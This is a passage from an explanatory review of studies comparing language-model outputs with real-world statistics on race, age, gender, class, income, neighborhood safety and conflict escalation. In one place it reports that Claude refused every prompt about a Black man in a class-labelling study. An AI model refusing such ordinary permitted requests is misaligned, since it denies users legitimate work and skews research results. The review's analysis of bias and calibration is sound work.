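*Laissez-Faire Harms*, an older study by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, measured both who appears in stories and what happens to them. The team collected 500,000 texts between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Llama 2, PaLM 2 and Claude 2.0. The prompts asked for stories about American classrooms, workplaces and relationships. Some prompts involved no difference in power, such as one about a student who excels in a subject, while others put one character in a weaker position, such as a struggling student who gets help from a star student.

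The researchers inferred race from first names, using the self-reported race of 27 million Florida voters. They counted each name proportionally, so a name with 70 percent White bearers would count as 0.7 of a White character. In the stories without a power difference, some minority groups were underrepresented by a factor of up to about 100 relative to their share of the US population. At that extreme, a group that makes up 10 percent of the population would supply one character in a thousand. The US population is a rough benchmark for a classroom, but American students are more diverse than the country as a whole, so comparing the stories with the student population would probably show a larger shortfall.

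The same groups appeared far more often in the weaker roles. Claude named a struggling student Juan 1,380 times and a star student Juan once. A count that ignored the roles would have included many Juans and perhaps shown no shortage of Hispanic students. All five models are long out of date, but a count that ignores roles can still hide this kind of difference. Likewise, the excess of Hispanic workers in the newer personas is hard to interpret without knowing which jobs they hold. The next section covers that mix of high- and low-status jobs.

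### Age as a firmer anchor

Age avoids some of these difficulties because a person has one date of birth, whatever categories a statistical agency uses, and belongs to only one age band at a time. US census data also show no clear difference in age between working women and working men from 2009 onward, so a source that consistently presents women as younger than men understates women's ages relative to men's.

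Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) based their *Nature* study, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, on the fact that women and men are the same age overall. They considered whether women could still be younger than men within every occupation, which would be possible if women worked more often in occupations with older staff. They found no correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median age, which makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because there are no census figures for age and gender together within single occupations.

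They first examined nearly 1.4 million images and video stills from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr, YouTube and elsewhere on the web. For the main Google collection, they searched for 3,495 social categories, from "doctor" to "neighbor", and had 6,392 people classify the faces. Women were younger than men, on average, in every collection. The table shows some of the age gaps.

| Images | Source of the ages | Women younger by |
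|---|---|---|
| Celebrities on IMDb | Birth dates | 6.5 years |
| Celebrities in Google Images | Birth dates | 5.4 years |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | Birth dates | 3.3 years |
| Faces from across the web | Software | 5.1 years |
| Google searches for social categories | Human judgment | 0.37 of an age band |
| Wikipedia images of social categories | Human judgment | 0.71 of an age band |

The last two rows can't be converted exactly into years because the age bands vary in width, from six years (12 to 17) to twenty (35 to 54).

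How old a face looks is a weaker measure than a birth date, since makeup and photo filters can change it. The celebrity collections avoid that problem, but they are a misleading sample of women in general. The famous women in those pictures really were younger than the famous men, so the pictures are accurate for celebrities. They mislead in much the same way that true reports of plane crashes mislead people about the risk of flying.

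To compare the images with the workforce, Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of the Google categories to census occupations and grouped them into five broad industries, the finest level at which census data on age by gender were available. In sales, service and production, working women were older than working men in every year they checked, but Google's images showed the men as older. In management, the images exaggerated the age gap. This is good evidence that the images diverge from the workforce, but the industries are too broad to measure the divergence for any particular job.

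They also report that the gap is widest for jobs with high status and pay. The correlations are real but very small, between 0.08 and 0.11, so status and pay each account for about 1 percent of the variation in the gap across occupations.

### Language models and résumés

Guilbeault and colleagues looked for the same pattern in text by comparing the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a researcher can measure whether "surgeon" is closer to a set of male sentences or a set of female ones, and likewise for old and young. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the correlation between "male" and "old" across the 3,495 categories was 0.87. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

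The nine models range from Word2Vec, which represents words but can't write sentences, to GPT-4. The measure gives the strength of an association, not a predicted frequency. A correlation of 0.87 means that categories closer to "male" also tend to be closer to "old", but it doesn't measure how many years younger the women in a model's output would be.

In June 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small model then available in ChatGPT, write résumés for 54 occupations. They used 16 female and 16 male names, chosen to be similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest, and requested 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, or 34,560 in total. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names in the same occupations. They had also graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model chose the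 names itself, the age gap was still 1.3 years, so the particular names don't explain it.

A gap of 1.6 years is small for any one applicant, but it is consistent, and the workforce figures give no reason to expect it. A check of gender alone would miss it, because the résumés could include the right number of women in every job and still show them as too young.

The model then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. The extra benefit for men was only about 0.04 points per year of age, or less than one point over 20 years, but with nearly 40,000 résumés it is statistically significant. It could matter to an employer who ranks applicants by score if most scores are within a few points of each other. Young women, however, scored higher than young men. In Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*,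 Guilbeault mentions this result as a sign that such biases hurt everyone.

Three experts commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025). Marian Blanco Ruiz, a lecturer in audiovisual communication, objected that the measuring tools are themselves biased, and wanted a qualitative analysis that also considered race and class. The researchers had anticipated part of this objection by testing their human judges on faces of known age, and found no difference in accuracy between male and female faces. Another expert pointed out that the study doesn't identify how the bias gets from the media into the models, and that the census data and the participants all came from the United States. Both points are fair. The images and the résumés are skewed in the same direction, but that alone doesn't show that one caused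 the other.

### What viewers came to believe

The study also tested whether skewed pictures change what people think, a question on which television researchers had disagreed. In November 2023, 459 Americans each gave estimates for 22 of the 54 occupations. One group searched Google Images for a picture of someone in the job, uploaded it, and then estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for pictures of unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same kind of estimate.

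For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.46 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. Participants were randomly assigned to search for images of jobs or not, but they chose which pictures to upload, and someone who already thinks of a job as one for young women might pick a picture to match. One of the experts at Science Media Centre Spain therefore overstated the effect by describing the 5.46 years as the amount by which image searches widen the perceived age gap.

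The control group allows a better estimate of the effect of searching. Its members had not searched for pictures of jobs, but those who thought an occupation was mostly female still guessed an average age 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly male. Among people who had searched, the gap between those who uploaded women and those who uploaded men was 0.84 years wider, so searching seems to have added to an existing gap. This comparison is imperfect because it uses the gender that the control group had in mind but the gender in the pictures that the searchers uploaded.

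Across the 54 occupations, the more the control group associated a job with men, the older they thought the ideal new employee should be (a correlation of 0.58). The search can't have caused this preference, because the control group had not looked at pictures of the jobs.

The participants saw search results, not text from a language model. A picture shows a face at once, while a résumé may reveal age only through a graduation date, so the effect of 0.84 years may not apply to people reading ChatGPT's text.

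## Wealth and social standing

Most of the job studies gave the model an occupation and recorded who it described in that job, so they can't show whether a model choosing the jobs itself would invent too many surgeons and too few cleaners. Other researchers have tested for a bias towards wealth and status by letting models choose the jobs, having them state people's social class, or asking them to predict real people's incomes. The results are mixed. GPT-4o-mini, for example, filled its profiles with designers, teachers and social workers but almost never called anyone upper class.

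### A workforce of professionals

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) had eight models invent people to take part in simulated group chats. The models ranged from a version of GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, and all are now well behind the strongest models. The prompt asked for an ordinary, common social role that "follows real social distribution patterns". Because it asked for realistic people rather than interesting characters, it is fair to compare the results with the real workforce. Llama 3.1 invented 5,300 people, and the other models invented 1,100 each.

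Another language model then sorted the roles by the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which groups jobs by type of work and required skill. Its "professionals" include teachers, doctors, engineers and lawyers, and its "elementary" workers include cleaners, kitchen helpers and laborers. The researchers compared the roles with estimates of world employment from the International Labour Organization. They also counted how often the classification's example job titles appear in Google's collection of digitized books.

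| | World workers, 2023 | Invented roles, range across models | Job mentions in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

Llama 4 had the highest shares of both professionals and managers. Together, these shares exceed those in the world's workforce by 62 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.62.

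Books mention professionals nearly 120 times as often as farm and elementary workers, relative to the number of people in each group. Bian and colleagues conclude that the models inherited this reporting bias. But the models match books only loosely, since DeepSeek Reasoner's share of professionals was about half the share in books and Llama 4's was higher. A later section covers how much of this kind of skew comes from text and how much from training.

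The world's workforce is a defensible reference because the prompt named no country. But the prompt was in English, and one of the invented people was a marketing coordinator in the suburbs of a mid-sized city, which sounds more like a rich country than the world as a whole. If the right reference were a country where 25 percent of workers are professionals and 10 percent are farm or elementary workers (invented round numbers), DeepSeek Reasoner's 26.6 percent professionals would be about right, while Llama 4's share would still be too high, at about two and a half times the reference. All eight models would still have too few farm and elementary workers, but the closest model's gap would shrink from 34 points to 4.

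Separating the two groups that make up the 40.2 percent would help, because a model that leaves out subsistence farmers may simply be describing a rich country. That wouldn't explain leaving out cleaners, since rich countries have plenty of them.

Sorting the roles into occupations also introduced some error. When the researchers labeled 100 roles by hand, they agreed with the model's labels on 83. Even if every disagreement were a mislabeled farm or elementary worker, the highest share for that group would rise only to about 23 percent, so labeling errors can't explain the whole shortfall from the world figure. DeepSeek Reasoner's 16-point excess of professionals is less certain, because it is no larger than the 17 percent disagreement rate. The classification also has no category for students or retired people, so the labeling model had to assign them an occupation.

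### Choosing a class label

Wang and colleagues had four models, all from 2024, write 200-word descriptions of people and then label each person lower-class, middle-class or upper-class. Some prompts gave only a name, while others gave the person's sex, race or generation.

The real shares came from Pew Research Center's *The State of the American Middle Class* (2024), which sorts people by household income. A household is upper-income if it has more than twice the median income, and lower-income if it has less than two-thirds of it, after adjusting for household size and local prices. For a three-person household in 2022, the upper tier started at about $187,000.

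The table shows the results for men. Each "name only" row covers 500 descriptions and each "sex stated" row covers 50. (Here and in the next table, some of the real shares are worked back from the published effect sizes.)

| | Upper | Middle | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| US men, by household income | 18% | 53% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini, name only | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini, sex stated | 2% | 84% | 14% |
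| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, name only | 6% | 94% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sex stated | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, name only | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, sex stated | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Command R+, name only | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| Command R+, sex stated | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Only Cohere's Command R+ described a population clearly richer than the real one. Llama's population was almost entirely middle class. GPT-4o-mini got the share of lower-class men almost exactly right when given only names, but it left out the upper class (*h* = −0.88, a large effect size by the usual convention).

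Command R+'s answers went from 42 to 86 percent when the wording changed. One possible reason is that the 500 descriptions used 100 different names, while the 50 repeated a single prompt, and models tend to give the same answer when the prompt stays the same.

The shares also varied by race. The next table gives the percentage of people in the upper class or upper-income tier. Each of the models' figures is based on 50 descriptions.

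| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US population, by household income | 21% | 9% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini, race stated | 6% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Effect size *h* for the row above | −0.46 | −0.61 | −0.57 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini, name only | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Command R+, race stated | 90% | 60% | 24% | 62% |
| Command R+, name only | 20% | 22% | 16% | 42% |

When race is stated, GPT-4o-mini's gaps are largest for White and Asian people, at 15 percentage points each. The effect size, *h*, is larger for Black and Hispanic people because it gives more weight to differences between proportions near zero.

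GPT-4o-mini's lower-class labels differed by race even more. When the prompt stated the person's race, it labeled 38 percent of Hispanic people and 14 percent of Black people lower class, but no White or Asian people, although 24 percent of each of these groups live in lower-income households. When the prompt gave only names, it labeled 44 percent of the people with "White" names lower class. However, those names don't represent White Americans well. The researchers chose the names most specific to each group among New York City babies, and GPT-4o-mini described 80 percent of the people with the White names as Jewish.

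Refusals distort one of Claude's results. When race was stated, Claude labeled 42 percent of the Black people upper class, but it refused every prompt about a Black man. Of the 25 Black women it described, it labeled 21 upper class.

### How many people are upper class?

The models chose a label, while Pew's figures measure income, and the share of Americans at the top depends heavily on the definition.

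| Who counts as being at the top | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| People who call themselves "upper class" rather than "upper-middle class" | 2% |
| People who call themselves "upper class" when "upper-middle" isn't an option | 7% |
| People who call themselves "upper class" or "upper-middle class" | 17% |
| People in households with more than twice the median income | 19% |
| Families with more than five times the poverty-line income | 35% |

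The first and third figures come from Gallup's *Steady 54% of Americans Identify as Middle Class*, and the second from Verasight's *Most Americans identify as middle class*, an August 2025 survey of 1,000 adults. The fourth is Pew's national figure for 2023. The last is from the American Enterprise Institute's *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper Middle Class* (2026). Its upper-middle class starts at $133,000 for a family of three, according to Fortune (2026), far below Pew's threshold for the upper tier.

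Wang and colleagues counted a model's answer of "upper-middle-class" as upper class, so Gallup's 17 percent is the closest match among surveys that asked people to describe their own class. That figure is also close to Pew's, which makes the income reference Wang and colleagues used better than it first appears. But the prompt offered only three labels, and for a model that kept to them, Verasight's 7 percent may be a fairer comparison, although that survey also offered "working class".

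GPT-4o-mini's zero for men's names is below every figure in the table, and Command R+'s 42 percent is above them all. But Claude's accuracy depends on which base rate is used. Given only names, it classified 6 percent of men and 8 percent of women as upper class, which is far too few by Pew's measure but about right by Verasight's.

Even a single organization's figures can differ. The 27 percent for Asian Americans comes from a large census survey and is adjusted for local prices. Pew Research Center's *The State of the Asian American Middle Class* (2024) gives 32 percent for 2023.

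### Good jobs without the label

A model's predictions can skew towards professional jobs and away from "upper class", partly because most professionals are not rich. According to the Pew Research Center, between 36 and 39 percent of US workers in computing, science and engineering, management, and business and finance lived in upper-income households in 2022, and about half or more lived in middle-income ones. A population made up only of these workers would have about twice the national share of upper-income people, but most of its members would still be middle-income or below.

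GPT-4o-mini also favored professions that aren't known for high pay. When Wang and colleagues gave it men's names, it made 48 percent of the men graphic designers, 22 percent teachers and 14 percent social workers. A researcher would find a strong skew in these profiles when checking for prestigious jobs, but not when checking for rich people.

Pay doesn't explain everything, though. When the prompt said the person was Asian, GPT-4o-mini made 92 percent of the people software engineers but only 12 percent upper class. At the real rate for computing workers, about a third of the whole group would live in upper-income households.

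The label may account for some of the rest. Few Americans call themselves upper class, even when they have high incomes. In Pew Research Center's January 2026 survey, *Many Americans say ‘working class’ describes them well*, half of upper-income adults said that "working class" described them extremely or very well. Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 61 percent of workers outside blue-collar jobs identified as working class. If writers share this reluctance, a model could learn to give people good jobs without learning to call them upper class. Command R+ used "upper class" freely, so this can't be true of all language models.

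The results for salaries are different again. A model could exaggerate how much people at the top earn, as in the personas that van der Linden and colleagues collected, while describing too few people as being there.

### Predicting incomes from census records

Older work uses descriptions of real people instead of invented ones. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 models descriptions of Americans from 2018 census records. The main task was to predict from ten facts, such as age and sex, whether a person's income was above $50,000. These facts don't determine income, so a good model should give a probability that reflects how often people who fit the description earn more than $50,000.

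The researchers judged these probabilities mainly by calibration. A model is calibrated if, among all the people to whom it assigns a probability *r*, a share *r* earn more than $50,000.

Suppose 70 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another earn more than $50,000. The table compares four invented models.

| Model | Probability for first group | Probability for second group | Calibration error | AUC |
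|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Overconfident | 90% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Underconfident | 55% | 45% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Same answer for all | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted people into ten bins by predicted probability and compared the expected number of high earners in each bin with the real number:

ECE = (1/*n*) Σ |real high earners in bin − sum of predicted probabilities in bin|

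For the overconfident model, the expected numbers are 90 and 10 and the actual numbers are 70 and 30, so the error is (20 + 20)/200, or 0.20. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen high earner a higher probability than a randomly chosen lower earner, with ties counting as half. It measures how well a model ranks people, regardless of the exact probabilities.

All four models correctly imply that half of the 200 people earn above $50,000. So a model can get the overall frequency exactly right and still be badly calibrated. Calibration isn't enough either, because the last model is calibrated but doesn't distinguish between the groups.

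Cruz and colleagues obtained the probabilities in two ways. In the first, they asked a multiple-choice question with two answers, below or above $50,000, and read the token probabilities of the answer letters, averaging over both orders of the options. In the second, they asked the model to state the probability as a number. The table gives the calibration errors for the eight models they tested both before and after instruction tuning.

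| Model | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Stated, before | Stated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
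| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

With multiple choice, instruction tuning made calibration worse in six of the eight pairs of base and tuned models. The base models' probabilities were close to 50 percent, while the tuned models' were often close to 0 or 100 percent. Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well before and after tuning, with an AUC of 0.86, but went from slightly underconfident to clearly overconfident.

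When Mixtral 8x7B was given only a person's place of birth and race, its probabilities became less extreme, as they should with less information. The tuned version's probabilities were still much more spread out than the base version's.

Asking for a number reduced the error for eight of the nine tuned models, but usually made the ranking slightly worse. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Cruz and colleagues also say that tuning improves the calibration of stated numbers, but their income results don't support that, because the error fell in four of the eight pairs and rose in the other four. The safer conclusion is that a tuned model's stated number usually has a lower error than its token probability.

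An ordinary statistical model trained on 1.5 million census records had almost no calibration error and an AUC of 0.90, higher than any language model's. It had a large advantage, since the language models were given no census examples. The language models did worse on some other outcomes. For example, when predicting whether someone had recently changed address, they ranked people less well than a simple linear model did.

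Some models were also calibrated differently by race. Among people equally likely to earn above $50,000, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people a probability 17 points lower, on average, than it gave Asian people. This was the largest such gap among the models. Some base models erred in favor of Black people.

Calibration error, like Wasserstein distance, doesn't show whether a model's estimates are too high or too low. The tuned Gemma 2B overestimated people's incomes. With multiple choice, it gave nearly everyone in the test a probability close to 100 percent of earning above $50,000, when about 37 percent did. Gemma 2B is a very small model, and all 17 models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are now mainly useful for what they show about the two ways of asking.

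### Whole distributions of income and wealth

None of these studies compares the full spread of incomes in an invented population with that in the real population. Splitting incomes at $50,000 can't reveal whether there are too many millionaires. Using three tiers is better, but it doesn't show how far apart incomes in those tiers are. In 2022, the median income of upper-income US households was 7.3 times that of lower-income ones. A model could get the size of every tier right and still produce a ratio of 3 or 30.

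A direct test would be to ask a model for several thousand random adults in a named country and year, with a household income for each. The incomes could then be compared with census data, using Wasserstein distance and the gaps at the median and near the top. The personas with salaries can't replace this test, because researchers chose their jobs and left out people without jobs.

Wealth is what people own minus what they owe, and it would need a separate comparison because it can differ from income. A retired couple with a paid-off house, for example, may have a low income but considerable wealth. The invented-roles, class-label and census studies measured jobs, labels and income, so they can't show whether models give people too many assets.

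## Violence, crime and war

Official figures on violence are an incomplete check on a model's predictions, because many victims of assault never tell the police and deaths in a remote war may go unrecorded. The results also differ by task. Models have predicted far more escalation in little-reported wars than took place, but they have also judged street scenes to be safe when most people found them unsafe. When models rate neighborhoods, their main error is about which places are dangerous.

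### Rating neighborhoods by name

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models how safe it is to walk alone at night in 77 areas of Chicago and 109 neighborhoods of Los Angeles. The models, which ranged from the very small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4, had to rate each place with a whole number from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). Each prompt identified the place by its name, by its latitude and longitude, or by both. Coordinates identify a place without naming it, so comparing the answers shows how the name affects the rating.

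The researchers averaged the ten numbers, weighting each by its token probability. A model that split its probability equally between 6 and 7 would score 6.5. On average, the ten numbers received at least 99 percent of the probability, so refusals hardly affected the results.

These ratings can't be converted to frequencies, because nobody can say how many assaults a 4 stands for. The study can therefore show whether models put the danger in the right places, but not whether they exaggerate it overall.

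When given only coordinates, most of the models gave almost every neighborhood the same rating. GPT-4o was the clearest exception. Its ratings in Chicago had a standard deviation of 0.67 with coordinates and 1.49 with names.

When the prompt included an area's name, ratings tended to fall as recorded violent crime rose. The rank correlation in Chicago ranged from −0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B to −0.80 for GPT-4o, so the names carry information about crime. But for all seven models, adding the name also lowered ratings more in Chicago areas with a larger share of Black residents and in Los Angeles neighborhoods with a larger share of Hispanic residents.

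The Chicago data can't show whether the second pattern is just a side effect of the first. Across the city's 77 areas, the share of Black residents and the rate of violent crime have a correlation of 0.75, so a model that based its ratings only on crime would produce similar ratings to one that used only race. When Nguyen and Lin ran a regression that accounted for crime and income, they found a clear effect of race only for GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that the other six models are fair, because a regression with such closely linked factors could easily miss a moderate effect.

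One way around the problem is to compare neighborhoods that have nearly the same crime rate but different residents. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 30 violent crimes per 1,000 residents, and one is 70 percent Hispanic while the other is 15 percent Hispanic. If a model rates the first at 4.5 and the second at 6, recorded crime can't explain the gap of 1.5 points. (These numbers are invented.)

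In Los Angeles, Nguyen and Lin paired neighborhoods that were at least 50 percent Hispanic with others that were at most 25 percent Hispanic. They used an algorithm to choose the pairs with the smallest total difference in crime rates, then dropped any pair whose rates differed by more than half a standard deviation, which left 28 pairs. Few areas of Chicago have both high crime and a small Black population, so a similar search there found only eight pairs, too few for a clear result.

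The table shows the results for Los Angeles. A negative gap means that the model gave the more Hispanic neighborhood a lower safety rating.

| Model | Rank correlation with violent crime | Average gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.58 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.38 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.73 | −1.87 |
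| DeepSeek V4 | −0.70 | −2.30 |

All seven gaps are statistically significant. With coordinates instead of names, the gap disappeared for every model except GPT-4o, where it shrank to −0.34.

The pairs have similar crime rates but different incomes, so the models could be penalizing poverty as well as ethnicity. The regression for Los Angeles accounts for both crime and income, and it still finds an ethnicity penalty in all seven models. It implies that GPT-4o-mini would rate a neighborhood that is 78 percent Hispanic 1.14 points lower than one that is 11 percent Hispanic with the same crime rate and income.

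GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 followed crime most closely and also had the widest gaps. Nguyen and Lin found a similar pattern: the better a model was at placing Los Angeles neighborhoods in the right part of the city, the more its ratings fell as the Hispanic share rose. They tested only seven models, and the relationship was much weaker in Chicago. If it holds, models that know more about a city may also absorb more stereotypes about it. Hiding the neighborhood names wouldn't solve this, because it would also remove most of the information about crime.

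Giving GPT-4o-mini the base rate did not remove the link between its ratings and a neighborhood's racial or ethnic makeup. When the prompt stated where the neighborhood ranked in the city for crime, the link with the share of Black residents in Chicago weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the link with the share of Hispanic residents became slightly stronger.

### What the police record

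Recorded crime depends partly on policing. If officers patrol one neighborhood heavily, they will find more drug possession and trespassing there, even if people elsewhere do the same things just as often. A model that learned from those records would rate the neighborhood as dangerous, and that rating would look accurate when compared with recorded crime.

Nguyen and Lin tested for this by sorting offenses according to how much the recorded number depends on where police are.

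- **Homicide:** the police record nearly every case.
- **Other violent crime:** victims usually report it.
- **Property crime:** victims often report it to claim insurance.
- **Discretionary offenses:** officers mostly find these themselves. They include drug offenses, trespassing and prostitution.

If the models' caution reflected policing, neighborhoods with more discretionary offenses should get lower ratings than others with the same homicide rate. In Chicago, they did not consistently get lower ratings. However, the rates of homicide and discretionary offenses have a correlation of 0.89 there, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

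In Los Angeles the correlation is only 0.18. With discretionary offenses held constant, all seven models gave lower ratings where there was more homicide, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.73. With homicide held constant, they gave slightly higher ratings where there were more discretionary offenses. The Los Angeles data leave out drug and vice offenses, which the police log separately, so the discretionary offenses in this test are mostly trespassing.

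The check makes it unlikely that the ratings simply reproduce patrol patterns, but it doesn't rule out underreporting by victims. If people in mostly Hispanic neighborhoods report fewer robberies and assaults, these neighborhoods could have higher real rates than others with the same recorded rate, and part of the models' penalty would be accurate. Matching neighborhoods on homicide alone would reduce that risk, but a single neighborhood may have so few homicides that its rate is mostly due to chance.

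The reference figure also doesn't quite fit the question, because it counts violent crimes per resident and, in Los Angeles, includes violence between intimate partners, much of which happens at home. Someone deciding whether to walk through a neighborhood at night needs the number of attacks per walk, which police records don't provide. A nightlife district with few residents could have a very high rate per resident and a much lower one per visitor.

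Arrest figures measure crime only indirectly. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested models on ten sets of US statistics, including FBI figures for arrests by sex and race. On the simpler questions, the best models averaged 41 out of 100 when they chose a probability directly and 22 when the researchers used the token probabilities of their answers. A score of 0 meant a model did no better than giving every answer the same probability. Arrests were among the models' best subjects.

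A model can reproduce arrest figures accurately and still be wrong about offenders. If men make up 80 percent of arrests for some offense (an invented figure), they make up 80 percent of offenders only if police are equally likely to arrest the men and the women who commit it. A prompt about who commits a crime and a table of arrests therefore describe different populations.

### Judging streets from pictures

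Models tend to rate street photographs as safer than people do. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, had four models label street images from 56 cities as safe or unsafe, and compared the labels with human judgments in Place Pulse 2.0.

| | Images labeled unsafe | Slope across cities |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 51.0% | 1 |
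| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.9% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.7% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18.7% | 0.53 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 5.5% | 0.23 |

The models kept much of the cities' order, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.71, but shrank the differences between cities. Based on the slope for GPT-5.1, if people found 20 percent of one city's images unsafe and 60 percent of another's, the model's shares would typically differ by about 21 points instead of 40.

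The 51 percent measures how safe places look to people, most of whom lived in richer countries, not how much crime happens there. It also depends on the cutoff score used to separate safe from unsafe. The models' shares varied with the persona in the prompt. All four models called more images unsafe when answering as a woman than as a man, and their answers without a persona were closer to those they gave as a man.

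### Forecasting escalation

Forecasts of war can be compared more directly, because a set of yes-or-no forecasts implies a frequency. Nemkova (2026, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*) asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether conflict would escalate in 22 countries. The main prompts gave only the country and a 30-day period. Conflict counted as escalating if deaths rose more than 30 percent above their recent level in ACLED, a database of political violence compiled from news, aid groups and governments.

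Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. In the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but conflict escalated in 53 of them, or 25 percent.

GPT-4o's predicted frequency has to be calculated from its precision and recall. Its precision was 0.221, meaning that 22.1% of the escalations it predicted happened, and its recall was 0.604, meaning that it predicted 60.4% of the escalations that happened.

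1. There were 53 escalations and GPT-4o predicted 60.4 percent of them, so it made 32 correct predictions of escalation.
2. Those 32 were 22.1 percent of all its predictions of escalation, so it made about 145.
3. Dividing 145 by 210 gives a predicted frequency of 69 percent.

In general,

predicted frequency = base rate × recall / precision

The predicted frequency is therefore correct whenever precision and recall are equal, even if both are very low. The same calculation for each country shows that a model can predict the correct frequency while predicting individual events poorly. Each row covers 30 cases.

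| Country | Actual escalations | Predicted by GPT-4o | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Central African Republic | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| DR Congo | 7 | 29 | 6 |
| Myanmar | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Somalia | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| South Sudan | 9 | 24 | 6 |
| Yemen | 8 | 11 | 3 |

For Somalia, GPT-4o predicted nine escalations and there were seven, so its predicted frequency was nearly right. But only one of the nine predictions was correct, and picking nine cases at random would have got about two right.

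In the four countries with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), conflict escalated in five of 120 cases. GPT-4o predicted no escalations there, so it missed all five. The formula doesn't work here, because a model that misses every escalation has a recall of zero however many false alarms it raises.

Missing all five is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems, because always giving the likelier answer is the most accurate strategy, as with the biased coin, and answering no every time was right in 96 percent of these cases. This doesn't justify Llama always answering yes, since always answering no would also have been more accurate in the seven countries where conflict escalated 25 percent of the time.

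Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and suggests that uneven news coverage causes this. The results fit the conclusion about sorting better than the explanation about coverage. Llama predicted escalation in all 30 cases for Israel, the country with the most coverage, although escalation happened only once. Both models also predicted it every time for Haiti, Mali and Sudan, which have a moderate amount of coverage.

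Other forecasting methods can also predict too much violence. Nemkova trained an ordinary statistical model on recent conflict data, without including the country as an input. In the countries with the most coverage, it predicted all five escalations but also raised 17 false alarms. In those with the least coverage, its precision and recall imply that it predicted escalation 56 percent of the time, more than twice the real frequency. Its training gave the two outcomes equal weight, which encourages predictions of the rarer one. In an example from *The geography of conflict* (2026), the early-warning system ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares on a map of the Kenya–Somalia border, but only seven squares had that many.

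More information brought GPT-4o's predicted frequency of escalation closer to the real one but made its forecasts worse. When Nemkova added the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months, the predicted frequency in the least covered countries fell from 69 percent to about 20 percent, close to the actual 25 percent. But the model then correctly predicted only eight of the 53 escalations, and its precision was 0.186, below the 0.252 expected from random guessing.

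The reverse happened in Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a much fuller file on each conflict and asked about the next 14 days in five countries, where conflict escalated in 65 of 310 cases, or 21 percent. They report recall and F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predicted escalations + actual escalations)

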